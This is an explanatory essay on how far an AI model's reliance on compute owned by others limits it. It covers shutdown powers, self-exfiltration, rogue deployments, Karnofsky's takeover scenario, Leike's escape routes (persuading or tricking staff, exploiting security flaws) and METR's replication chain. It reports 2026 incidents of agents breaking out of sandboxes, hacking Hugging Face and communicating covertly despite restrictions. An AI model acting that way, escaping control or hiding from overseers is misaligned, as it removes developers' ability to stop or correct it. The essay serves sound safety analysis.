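# Dependence of a digitally confined AI on compute it does not control

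## What it means for an AI to run on someone else's computers

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The best-known models (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini) run in data centres, which are buildings full of networked servers, and people reach them over the internet. Such a model has no body or computer of its own. To run, it needs compute, meaning chips, memory, power and network connections, and that compute belongs to a company. The company can watch the model, slow it down, stop it or delete it. AI safety researchers disagree about how much protection this control gives if a model starts to act against its developer's wishes. Much of the disagreement depends on facts about how a model runs and who owns what it needs to run.

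### What is running when a model runs

Training produces a file of the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model.

The file does nothing until someone loads the weights into the memory of suitable chips (usually several, because a large model does not fit on one) and starts inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. The software converts the text so far into numbers, and the chips combine those numbers with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and starts another round. An answer of a thousand fragments takes roughly a thousand rounds. If the chips stop at round four hundred, the answer stops there, and no part of the model keeps running elsewhere.

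An instance is one running session of a model. Many instances can share one set of weights and one server, since only the text being processed differs between them. "The model" in a news story can therefore mean the weights file, a single conversation, or ten thousand simultaneous conversations, and an owner who wants to stop it would have to do something different in each case.

Most of the worry concerns agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The model plans in text. A separate program, the agent harness, turns that text into an action, such as opening a file or sending a web request, then turns the outcome back into text for the model to read. The harness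 can also hold an action until a human approves it. The study uses a separate term, "scaffold", for the software that supplies tools and memory, but "harness" is often used for both.

The model is idle between steps. While the harness waits for another program to finish, the agent amounts to stored text. An agent that works for a day makes many separate requests for inference, and whoever runs the server can refuse any of them.

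An agent's harness and its model's weights can sit on different machines. An agent that runs its own weights needs powerful hardware, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) explains, but an agent that calls a model over the internet can work from a consumer laptop. If such an agent's harness ends up on a stranger's laptop, that laptop holds the agent's notes and tools, but the agent stops working as soon as the model's developer refuses its requests. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download the weights and the developer can't refuse requests to a copy that someone else is running.

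### Who owns the machine

The developer, at the top, is the company that trained the model and usually runs the software that serves it. Its control is fine-grained. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of vendors' published controls, records that Anthropic may throttle, suspend or terminate access for an organisation that violates its usage policy, and may block or modify outputs. Anthropic does not publish all the criteria it uses. These measures apply to customers, but a developer should have at least as much power over agents that work inside the company, since its own staff operate the system.

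The next layer below the developer is the compute provider, which owns servers and rents them out. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at its Colossus and Colossus II sites, according to SpaceX's filing to go public (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX is also a competitor, and trains its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. Either party can end the deal on 90 days' notice. A provider could cut power to its servers much faster than that, though it might face legal action afterwards.

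A provider can stop rented servers and wipe their disks. It can generally see the load, traffic and bill, but not the text that the developer sees. The provider may not own the chips. The trade news site Forkast counted seven arrangements behind Anthropic's compute, one of them still in preliminary talks. Under one of these, a company set up for the financing buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Such an owner probably employs nobody who could stop a program running on the chips.

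The data centre's owner and the firms that supply its electricity and network connections can also disrupt a model. The owner can shut a hall, and a power company can cut the supply, though backup generators will keep a well-built data centre going for a while. A network supplier can isolate the site, which leaves a model running but unable to reach anything outside. None of them can easily tell one model's servers from another's, so each would disrupt a great deal of unrelated work along with the target. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* nonetheless treats this layer as a real backstop, because a developer knows where its data centre is and can shut the whole place down, or even destroy it, though either would be costly.

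Governments can influence these layers from outside. Article 40(3) of South Korea's Framework Act on AI provides for orders that require an AI business to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of legal powers to halt AI systems. The order is addressed to the company, which must carry it out itself.

### Five powers that people call "switching it off"

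Official language tends not to distinguish between these powers. In the wording collected in *The Law of Stop*, the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use. Someone who has to act on that needs to know which of several quite different actions to take.

The mildest power a developer has over a model running on its computers is to read the model's output and reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the developer can keep that text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the evaluation group METR access to raw chains of thought when it examined their internal agents in early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Reading doesn't change the model, so there is nothing to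 undo. But the developer's other powers depend on it, because nobody stops an agent that looks fine. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the systems can do.

An owner can also limit an AI's speed or budget by giving it fewer chips, allowing fewer requests per minute, or capping its spending. These limits take moments to impose or lift, but they restrain an AI less than one might hope. Redwood Research points out that an unmonitored agent with ten chips for one hour could still take thousands of actions in sequence, and could use them to look for a way to get more compute.

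Ending an instance is what most people picture when they think of an off switch. The session closes and the chips go to other work. The weights don't change, and anyone with access can start a new instance a second later. If the harness saved the session's text, the new instance can pick up roughly where the old one left off, so this kind of stopping is far more reversible than the word "kill" suggests. Ending one instance also may not be enough, because agents hand tasks to other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites an observation, relayed by the legal scholar Kolt, that stopping one agent may also require intervening on each of its sub-agents. Some products guard against unwanted resumption. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, software for running agents, deleting an agent's sandbox (the closed environment it works in) also cuts off its supervisor program, so a frozen agent cannot resume.

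Withdrawing passwords and network access works differently, since the instance may keep running but cannot reach anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a scheme in which cancelling one agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those held by its chain of sub-agents. This would solve much of the problem of controlling large numbers of agents. NVIDIA states that its Sentry design, which watches agents from outside the machine they run on, can within milliseconds quarantine an agent that tries to leave its boundary. An owner can reverse all this by issuing new credentials. However, cancelling the credentials an owner issued does not disable a password the agent obtained elsewhere without the owner's knowledge.

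The owner's remaining power is to delete every copy of the weights. This is irreversible, because training again from scratch would produce different weights. It also fails if even one usable copy survives, whereas the other four powers still work on whatever the owner runs, even if a copy exists elsewhere. Copies may be on serving machines, in backups and with cloud partners. The owner of an open-weight model loses the ability to delete every copy on the day of release.

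A forum post, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, recounts a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players unplugged all the servers internationally but still judged that they had lost, because it took them months and by then the AI was hiding on a few computers. The exercise is evidence of little beyond what its players found plausible, but the worry that surviving copies would be hard to find is sound. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) tries to address it by suggesting chips that encrypt weights during training, so that a file is useless outside approved machines without a decryption key. The owner would then need to guard the key rather than find every copy. This would help only with models trained on such chips.

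### Four events that news reports confuse

"Escaped" and "went rogue" have described many kinds of events in 2026. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the headlines by cause and found, among others, an attack on a containment system, a badly configured test and a controlled study with a decoy. Some people object to the vocabulary. In one case involving Anthropic's agents, a commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) said they "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Asking where the model is running and who knows about it gives useful categories without considering motive.

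Breaking into another system means getting unauthorised access to someone else's computer, which human criminals do daily. When an AI agent does it, the model normally keeps running on its owner's chips and sends its commands over the network.

In a sandbox breakout, an agent reaches systems outside the closed environment it was given. The weights again stay where they were, and the owner can still use all five powers if someone notices the breakout. Breakouts often happen together with break-ins. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) summarizes one such case, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded.

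Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights to hardware outside its owner's control. If the copy then runs there, it is an escaped copy. The developer loses all five powers over it, and the owner of the new hardware gains them. Self-replication is a broader term for a model setting up a working copy of itself on another machine, regardless of who owns that machine, so an experiment can demonstrate self-replication without any copy escaping.

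METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Redwood Research, whose post introduced the term, used it more broadly for any deployment without the developer's safety measures, including a stolen model in a thief's data centre. The internal case, in which agents run the developer's own model unmonitored on the developer's own chips, needs its own name. Redwood Research suspects that an internal rogue deployment is harder to prevent than exfiltration, since a developer can cap how much data leaves the building, but easier to end once someone finds it.

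*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) makes similar distinctions. Sourbut wrote that breaking in and breaking out had both already happened, while full escape and "insider infiltration", which is close to an internal rogue deployment, were still hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". METR had concluded that agents inside the four companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to grow substantially within months. METR was judging what could have happened, and reported no actual case alongside this conclusion.

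### The question and three answers to it

Whoever controls the computers an AI model runs on can switch it off, which no employer can do to a human remote worker. People disagree about how much safety this provides. Some think it is a real limit, because a model can do nothing without compute that other people own, monitor and can withdraw. Others expect that a capable enough model could leave by copying its weights to other hardware and earning or stealing what it needs to keep running there. Still others think a model would not need to leave, because it could escape control while running on its owner's machines if the owner failed to notice or was unwilling to stop it.

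## The case that dependence on others' hardware limits what an AI can do

The view that dependence is a real limit is easiest to understand as a reply to an opposing argument, which Holden Karnofsky made in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. He asked readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation with only an internet connection. He argued that anyone would worry about those people, so a large population of AIs without bodies deserves the same worry.

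Karnofsky put aside the question of why AIs might attack and asked only whether they could win. His argument rests on the number of AIs, so he did not assume that they would be cleverer than people. He supposed that around 2036 a company trained the first AI that could do anything a human can do remotely from a computer. For the computing this would take, he chose two figures from within the range of uncertainty in a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra: about 10^30 arithmetic operations to train the AI, and about 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. So a company that used as much computing to run the AI as it had used to train it could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could also earn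 money to rent more chips.

Karnofsky's analogy between 300 million AIs and hostile people on another planet, linked to Earth by the internet, leaves out the AIs' dependence on hardware they don't control. The people on the other planet grow their own food, so if Earth cut the link, they would survive and could try something else. The AIs run only while a company chooses to use its chips for them, and Karnofsky's calculation starts from that company's computing budget. In a closer analogy, the 300 million attackers would be in life-support capsules in the basement of the organisation they meant to attack, and that organisation would control the capsules from outside.

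### A remote worker and a confined AI

The table compares the AI with a human who works remotely, because that is Karnofsky's benchmark. It assumes that every copy of the AI's weights is still on hardware its developer owns or rents.

| | Human remote worker | Confined AI |
|---|---|---|
| What does it need to go on existing? | Food, water, shelter and medicine, from many possible suppliers | Chips, power and cooling while it runs, and a stored copy of the weights if anyone is to restart it |
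| Who can lawfully end it? | Almost nobody; an employer can end only the job | The developer can end any instance or delete the weights; a compute provider can stop its servers, subject to contract |
| Can others read its reasoning? | No, except through what the person says and does | In part: the developer has any reasoning the model writes out and every number inside it |
| Can others alter or pause it? | They can persuade or imprison the person, who goes on thinking | Yes: more training alters it, and a paused instance does nothing at all |
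| Can anyone copy it? | No | Yes, exactly, given the weights and enough compute |

The entry on reasoning is weaker than it looks. A developer has a complete record of its model, which no employer has of an employee's brain. But *quick takes on ai is easy to control*, a short forum post, points to a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. Its author thinks researchers could probably close the gap eventually, since artificial networks are easier to study than brains, but doubts they will do it in time.

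### Bargaining, secrecy and long plans

A confined AI lacks much of a remote worker's bargaining power because it can't resign and sell the same skills elsewhere. If an instance refuses a task, the developer can close it, start another with different instructions, or train the next version not to refuse. The AI's promises are also less reliable because the developer might soon delete it. This weakens the sincere offer that Karnofsky imagines AIs making to recruit human helpers, in which they say that AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their friends well.

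Weak bargaining power could also make an AI more dangerous. If it had goals that its developer would dislike, and could gain nothing by asking, it might do better to act early, before the next round of training changed those goals. Dependence on others' hardware would then make the attempt less likely to succeed, but no less likely to happen. The AI would be in a much stronger position if its owner came to rely on it too heavily to stop it, which is one way an AI might escape control without leaving the hardware it runs on.

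Secrets are harder for an AI to keep. A human conspirator can think in private and meet a contact in a park. A confined AI's requests to the outside world pass through its agent harness, where the developer can record them. The developer can also put the same model through a thousand staged opportunities to misbehave, while a spy-catcher usually gets one or two tries at each spy. (A model that recognised the staging could behave well until it was over, so this advantage shrinks as models get better at spotting tests.)

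Kapoor and Narayanan describe OpenAI agents that used an old wiki website to communicate with one another during an evaluation, despite restrictions on doing so. They take the incidents of 2026 as evidence that misbehaviour surfaces early, while agents are still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. Their reading of the known incidents is fair, but those incidents are weak evidence about any that went undetected.

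Dependence on others' hardware probably limits an AI most in carrying out long-term plans. A person can remember a plan for ten years without writing anything down, but an instance of an AI may last minutes or days, and anything it leaves for later instances sits in files that the developer can read, edit or wipe. Developers also replace their models frequently, and a successor may not share its predecessor's goals.

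Instances of one model might coordinate without exchanging messages, because they share weights and could each arrive at the same plan separately. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. He leaves open how they would coordinate, beyond suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. Instances that each worked out the same plan would not need email, but the plan would last only as long as the model stayed in service.

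### Lee's case for ordinary supervision

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks owners can make good use of these advantages. His article *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* starts with his own test of Claude Code, a programming agent that ran on his computer and asked permission before doing anything risky. He often didn't understand the requests, soon got tired of them, and gave blanket permission for many common commands. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had warned about this pattern in a 2024 paper with several colleagues. They predicted that competing organisations would check an AI's work less and less because checking takes time.

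Lee proposes restricting what an agent can reach, so that nobody has to approve each step. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. Companies apply it loosely to employees, whose work varies too much for anyone to predict which files they will need. Because an AI can be duplicated, its owner can start a fresh copy for every task, put it in its own closed environment and give it only what that task requires. If the result is poor, the owner can delete the copy and try again.

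For big decisions, Lee relies on organisations' existing habit of having others review a written proposal before anyone carries it out. An AI might one day design a factory in five minutes, but builders would still take months or years to put it up. A month of human review would therefore add relatively little delay, and the reviewers would often know things that the AI didn't, such as what a customer had said in private. Lee expects banks, hospitals and carmakers to keep their reviews because a serious mistake harms them more than delay does, which is also why they tolerate so much bureaucracy now.

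One reader objected that a closed environment holds only an AI that can't break out of it, and that human approval protects only against an AI that can't persuade the people giving it. Lee ended his article by saying he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and the reader thought his whole argument depended on that. The sandbox breakouts of 2026 give the objection some support, since they didn't require a superintelligence. But Kapoor and Narayanan judge that control methods known at the time would have prevented the most prominent breakout, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If they are right, that breakout is better evidence of what OpenAI had neglected than of what closed environments can do.

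Kapoor and Narayanan are the best-known academic defenders of a position close to Lee's. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, argued against treating AI as something like a separate species. Karnofsky's other planet is a clear example of that tendency. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had written that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, because they had made too little of how uneven its abilities are. They now call the control of AI agents an unsolved problem that needs more investment, though they still expect an extra dollar to do more good there than in alignment, the effort to give AI systems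 the right goals. They remain cautiously optimistic that, with the right investment and policy, control can keep pace with what agents can do.

### Who repairs the power lines

An AI would also depend on people to repair machines as they wear out, and this would limit it even if no owner ever noticed a reason to act. In an earlier article for Understanding AI, Lee pointed out that few if any robots could mend overhead power lines, fix underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Driverless vehicles have since begun to do some of the driving, but most of the list still holds true. An AI that turned against people would start without workers, infrastructure or raw materials of its own.

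In the discussion below that article, Lee said he couldn't accept the step in Karnofsky's post where AIs develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Even an AI with a trillion dollars and the labour of a million virtual workers, he argued, would need a permit for a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The skilled workers it hired would realise they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. A deserted island would first need a port and an airport, which might take years, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make light weapons, but a global war also requires heavy equipment that they couldn't make.

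That is a good argument against a takeover that requires an army. Another contributor replied that an AI could give instructions through systems that people already obey. Amazon warehouse workers pack the items a computer assigns them, and drivers follow the route on the map. It is hard to see how this would let an AI rule the world, but smaller-scale harm would not require a factory. Lee's remedy is for humans to keep control of weapons and key infrastructure. A reader pointed out that this would be expensive, since it means giving up much of what AI and robots could earn in the physical world. So the protection Lee describes exists today largely because robots don't work well, and keeping it once they do would require an expensive policy.

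A post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone at once would probably destroy itself too, because nobody would be left to maintain its hardware. The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades that AI may kill everyone, and who in 2022 compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second. According to the post, power stations need human operators and a steady flow of spare parts. The chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with a few key firms at each step, scattered across the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads, and other companies have struggled to copy it even while those engineers are alive.

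The post grants that a very capable AI might work all this out, but says that it could not be sure without trying and would be risking its whole future on untested skills. If it practised first, humans could spot that much more easily than a hidden motive, because it is hard to make semiconductors discreetly. It could instead persuade or force people with the right skills to work for it, but they are numerous and live in many countries. The argument would fail if the AI did not care whether it survived, although an AI with no long-term goals would also have less reason to seize control. The post admits that murder-suicide happens among humans and that nobody can rule it out for AIs.

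A critical reader replied that the author had not approached the problem as an AI determined to solve it would, and had missed some obvious partial solutions. One example is a data centre with its own solar panels and a warehouse full of spare chips, which could outlast the public grid by years if it had robots that could replace failed parts. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days after it started to carry out its plan. The post doesn't answer the interesting question of how long it would need them.

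The argument is also narrower than it seems. Dependence gives an AI a reason not to kill the people who keep it running, but no reason not to rob them, hide from them or rule them. While the economy works, an AI with money can buy electricity and chips like any other customer. It would need to secure only a small part of the supply chain at first, perhaps no more than some servers and a way to pay for running them.

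*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post from the worried side of the debate, accepts much of this. Without robots that can run an economy alone, an AI would still depend on a few data centres, which airstrikes, sabotage or power cuts could disable. Other countries would probably see the robots being built and attack before they were ready. The post suggests that an AI could avoid this by secretly taking over one country, ruling it through human puppets and building the robots there. It suggests this might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, but gives no calculation to support the figure. It also notes that an AI could rule the world without robots by forcing humans to do the work.

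### How long the need for people will last

Ajeya Cotra, whose cost estimates Karnofsky used and who now works at METR, has tried to make this dependence possible to forecast. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AIs, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that sustain them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human dropped dead. Such a population would have to keep repairing and replacing its equipment just to stay running. To grow, it would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and construct buildings to house them. Ability alone would not be enough under this definition, because an AI that could run power stations might still lose power if humans had kept control of them.

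In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate that Asterisk magazine published in 2026, Cotra and Lee explained why they disagree about when there could be a population of AIs that doesn't need humans. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten. Lee thinks this is far too soon. He put the chance within twenty years below 10 per cent, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

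Lee and Cotra disagree partly about robots' bodies. Lee doubts that any current humanoid robot comes close to a human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. He thinks durability is an even bigger problem, because a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. After visiting Starship, whose simple wheeled robots deliver lunches, he wrote that such machines seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere, and he couldn't say exactly why. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because their software is poor, and that if AI fixed it, the bodies factories already produce would suddenly be worth much more.

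Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate once good robots existed and production was doubling every year. If factories build 10,000 useful humanoids this year and double their output annually, there will be a million after about seven years, ten million after about ten, and a hundred million after a little over thirteen, provided none breaks. Robots could therefore meet Cotra's ten-year forecast if a few million are enough and the first useful ones arrive almost at once. If an AI economy needs a hundred million, or if the robots wear out as fast as Lee expects, ten years is too short without some faster method. The method Cotra has in mind is for very intelligent systems to invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves and make humanoid robots unnecessary. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but thinks it could take decades.

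They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thought that if every employee in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might well take decades to restart the world's chip factories. Cotra answered that companies will train AI systems on those jobs, because chips are scarce and automating their production would be profitable, and that future systems may also learn unfamiliar work quickly by trial and error. Her answer is plausible for a chip factory but less convincing for the thousands of obscure suppliers upstream, a point that the interviewer, Clara Collier, raised. For those suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that could learn almost any task.

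Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts that human-level AI will arrive early, holds a view closer to Cotra's. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, he agrees that bodies and infrastructure will become the main bottleneck once such an AI exists in data centres, and he expects the economy to transform rapidly to remove it.

An AI may become dangerous before it is fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI population relies on tens of millions of people. She wants someone to work out the real number and track it each year, because the danger changes as it falls. Nobody could secretly coerce ten million workers, but coercing a thousand might be possible. Lee doubts that the number will get that low soon. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there to do the 1 per cent of the job that its machines can't, and the same is true of logging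 and of work in crawl spaces and on telephone poles. He does expect that, a decade or more before robots can replace people, an AI could in theory run a society in which humans wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, though he hopes that people wouldn't tolerate it. Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on humans for important physical work. In that world, the AIs would need to keep people alive to do the work.

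### Karnofsky's reply about servers and bodies

Karnofsky anticipated the objection that humans could unplug the servers AIs run on. He granted that they could, and that this would hinder hostile AIs, but he thought a large population of AIs would probably find some way to make itself safe from shutdown. To the objection that AIs lack bodies, he answered that they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through trading and research.

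In an appendix he describes the AIs' goal as an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories without fear that anyone would switch them off. Human allies might rent the servers and buy the land in their own names, using money from inventions or trading strategies supplied by the AIs. AIs that found security holes in their own company's systems might fake signs of normal work and use its data centre as the headquarters. If armies had already handed over enough drones, AIs might defend territory openly or make a deal with a government. They could then grow until the likely losses from attacking them looked too great, as they do for many small countries today.

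He also considers a cautious world that runs very few human-level AIs. A great many chips in that world could run such an AI but would be busy with other things, which the researcher Carl Shulman compares to dry tinder waiting for sparks. A single AI that broke into enough servers to make a few copies of itself could start earning money and expanding, and from outside it might look like a group of people renting computers for a finance business. In his view, limiting the number of AIs therefore doesn't remove the problem.

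Karnofsky calls the appendix speculative, and it is best read as a list of possibilities. It also concedes more to the other side than its tone suggests, because its AIs want a headquarters to stop humans from attacking or shutting down the few places where most of the servers are. So Karnofsky and Lee hold much the same view of an AI that is still confined, but they disagree about how hard it would be to escape confinement. Lee is right that permits, suspicious recruits and conspicuous deliveries would get in the way of a robot factory. Karnofsky is right that a customer can generally rent servers without turning up in person, so Lee's obstacles would do little to prevent that. But an AI that moved onto rented servers would still depend on other people's hardware, even if the owners did not know who was renting it.

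### How the comparison holds up

Humans also depend on others, but an AI can be stopped more quickly and completely. Few remote workers could feed themselves for a year, a bank can freeze their accounts, and a court can send them to prison. But a person with a frozen account can borrow from a friend, and a prisoner can still think, talk to a lawyer and plan for release. An AI can do nothing once its servers lose power, and a single company can cause that without asking a judge.

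People can become powerful while depending on others. A dictator relies on other people for food and protection, and would fall if they all refused at once. They seldom do, because each is afraid to refuse alone. An AI used by thousands of firms might be protected in a similar way, since no firm would want to be the first to give it up. The comparison is weak as long as one developer can stop the model everywhere, and becomes stronger if many owners hold copies of the weights. Except in that case, needing other people's hardware still limits what an AI can do.

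The entry on who can lawfully shut the AI down also holds, as a statement about rights. It doesn't cover how fast owners have used those rights, which is a matter of record. The entry on reasoning holds only in part, because people can have a model's numbers without understanding them. Kapoor and Narayanan report that some safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make their written reasoning less informative too.

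The strongest argument is that the hardware's owner can pause and alter the AI, a power no one has over people. Unlike a person who has died, a stopped AI can be restored from a backup, so the threat of being switched off may do little to deter an AI that expects to be restarted. But switching it off still prevents it from acting in the meantime, which is mostly what an owner wants.

Copying can help either the developer or the AI. Inside the developer's data centre, the developer can test one copy, discard another and keep an older version in reserve. It would have none of these advantages over an escaped copy, and might be slow to find out that one existed, because the original model would still be answering questions as usual, whereas an employee who defects is noticeably absent.

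## The case that an AI could leave and support itself

An escaped AI that paid for rented servers would look like an ordinary customer, so the servers' owner would have no reason to switch it off. People who worry about this disagree over whether escaping or surviving afterwards is harder, and over how much an escaped copy could do if it managed both.

### Leike's question

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, thought the hard part for an AI would be escaping its owner's control. By 2023, researchers had begun to test models for many worrying abilities, from helping with biological weapons to doing machine-learning research. In an essay that year, *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, Leike argued that the most important question for the risk that a model had the wrong goals was whether it could steal its own weights and copy them to a server its owner didn't control.

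Leike used "control" to mean the power to stop, restrict, move or delete a model. This power might not prevent the first harm, but it would limit later harm. If the model were on someone else's server, the model's owner could only contact the administrators, who might not answer or might refuse, and legal ownership of the weights would be little help in the meantime. Leike also thought an escape would probably be irreversible, because the model or anyone who found it could easily make backups, and nobody could be sure of finding them all.

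Leike thought a model could escape by persuading an employee to copy the weights, tricking an employee into doing it, or finding security flaws in the systems it ran on. Its chances depend on the company as well as the model, since a mediocre persuader is more likely to succeed if hundreds of employees can access the weights. Leike therefore wanted each company to test its models against its own engineers and servers. Security plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its safety policy web page, address the same weakness. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, with someone else's approval, and decoy weight files would help expose intruders.

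Many companies were then testing for a different ability, which *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) named "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). A model capable of ARA can acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems. Leike held that these skills matter only once a model's weights are outside its developer's control. He also expected survival to be easier than getting the weights out, because far more people could rent a server and set up a program on it than could steal a leading AI company's weights. A model that stole its own weights would therefore probably be able to support itself.

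Leike himself pointed out that better security makes an escape less likely, but also means that any model that does escape will be more capable, and so more harmful once it is out.

His ordering makes sense for a model whose weights are secret and well guarded. It is no reason for reassurance about open-weight models, which in his words are "already exfiltrated with their release", or about a model whose weights a person has stolen. The only obstacle left for those models is having the skills to survive.

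Leike didn't expect an escaped model to take over the world. He thought it would probably become outdated, because training a better one requires a great many chips and world-class skill. If it did know how to improve itself, its former owner could use the same method, provided the owner could keep the improved versions aligned. The escaped model would also face an alignment problem, since it couldn't be sure that an improved version would share its goals. He thought it might settle for earning enough to pay its cloud bills, quite possibly through crime. Other criminals might then steal it, or it might try to sabotage laws against rogue AI. Leike said this wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic, but would be bad enough that companies had to prevent it.

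After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, people asked whether the weights had left OpenAI's servers too. In a forum thread called *But have the weights left the server*, participants argued that copying the weights out would have set off many more alarms than the break-in did. That argument assumes that OpenAI kept its weights well separated from the machines the agents had reached, and someone in the thread questioned how such a separation would work. The break-in was hardly any evidence that the weights had left if the separation was good, but much stronger evidence if it was poor.

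### METR's chain of steps

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) is the fullest account of what might happen after a model's weights get out. The scenario has five steps. First, the weights leave their owner's control through theft, publication or the model's own efforts. Second, a copy obtains compute. Third, it earns enough to pay for more copies, and the population grows. Fourth, the population avoids shutdown, perhaps by working from hidden clusters of chips. Fifth, it does serious harm. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth, but said it was not prioritizing this threat.

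Those two judgements are compatible. A chain of steps can be unlikely to succeed even if no single step is a decisive barrier, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The weights get out | 10% | 10% |
| A copy obtains compute | 80% | 8% |
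| The population grows large | 40% | 3.2% |
| It avoids shutdown | 50% | 1.6% |
| It does serious harm | 50% | 0.8% |

None of the steps after the first looks like much of an obstacle, but the estimated probability of completing the whole chain is only about 0.8 per cent. For an open-weight model, the first step has already happened, so the probability based on the same figures is 8 per cent.

Two mistakes are easy to make when multiplying the chances of each step. The first is to use the chance that a typical model could do the step, instead of the chance for a model that has done all the earlier ones. Perhaps one model in five could rent a server unaided, but if Leike is right, nearly every model capable of robbing an AI company could. The second is to forget that there may be many attempts. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 0.8 per cent chance of success, would give about a 15 per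 cent chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts would tend to fail or succeed together because they would face many of the same defences, which makes the true figure hard to guess.

*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks, divides replication into obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, copying itself onto new compute and persisting there. A model must do all four to replicate, so one that does well on most of them could still fail at the hardest.

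### The argument of 2024

Some months before METR published its analysis, one of its researchers joined a debate on the forum LessWrong about how much this threat mattered. Charbel-Raphael Segerie (2024), who worked at an AI safety centre in Paris, had argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that it was badly neglected. Segerie began with a break-even price. If a chip costs a dollar an hour to rent, and an AI can reliably earn more than that with it, the AI can support itself and put the surplus towards another copy.

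If each copy earned $1.10 an hour, paid a dollar in rent and spent the other ten cents on more copies, the population would grow by 10 per cent an hour and be nearly nine million times larger after a week. Something such as a lack of customers or chips would stop this growth sooner, and Segerie expected the numbers to level off. He worried that the surviving copies would be impossible to remove, because people would already have downloaded the weights, copies could lie dormant on private computers, and switching off the internet would disrupt the supply of food to cities. He put a 60 per cent chance on an irreversible, gradual loss of control if AIs became able to replicate, hide and resist shutdown.

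He also thought natural selection would make matters worse over time, since the copies that survived would be the ones that behaved as if they wanted to survive. He guessed the ability might be six months or five years away. More than two years later, Sourbut still described full escape as hypothetical.

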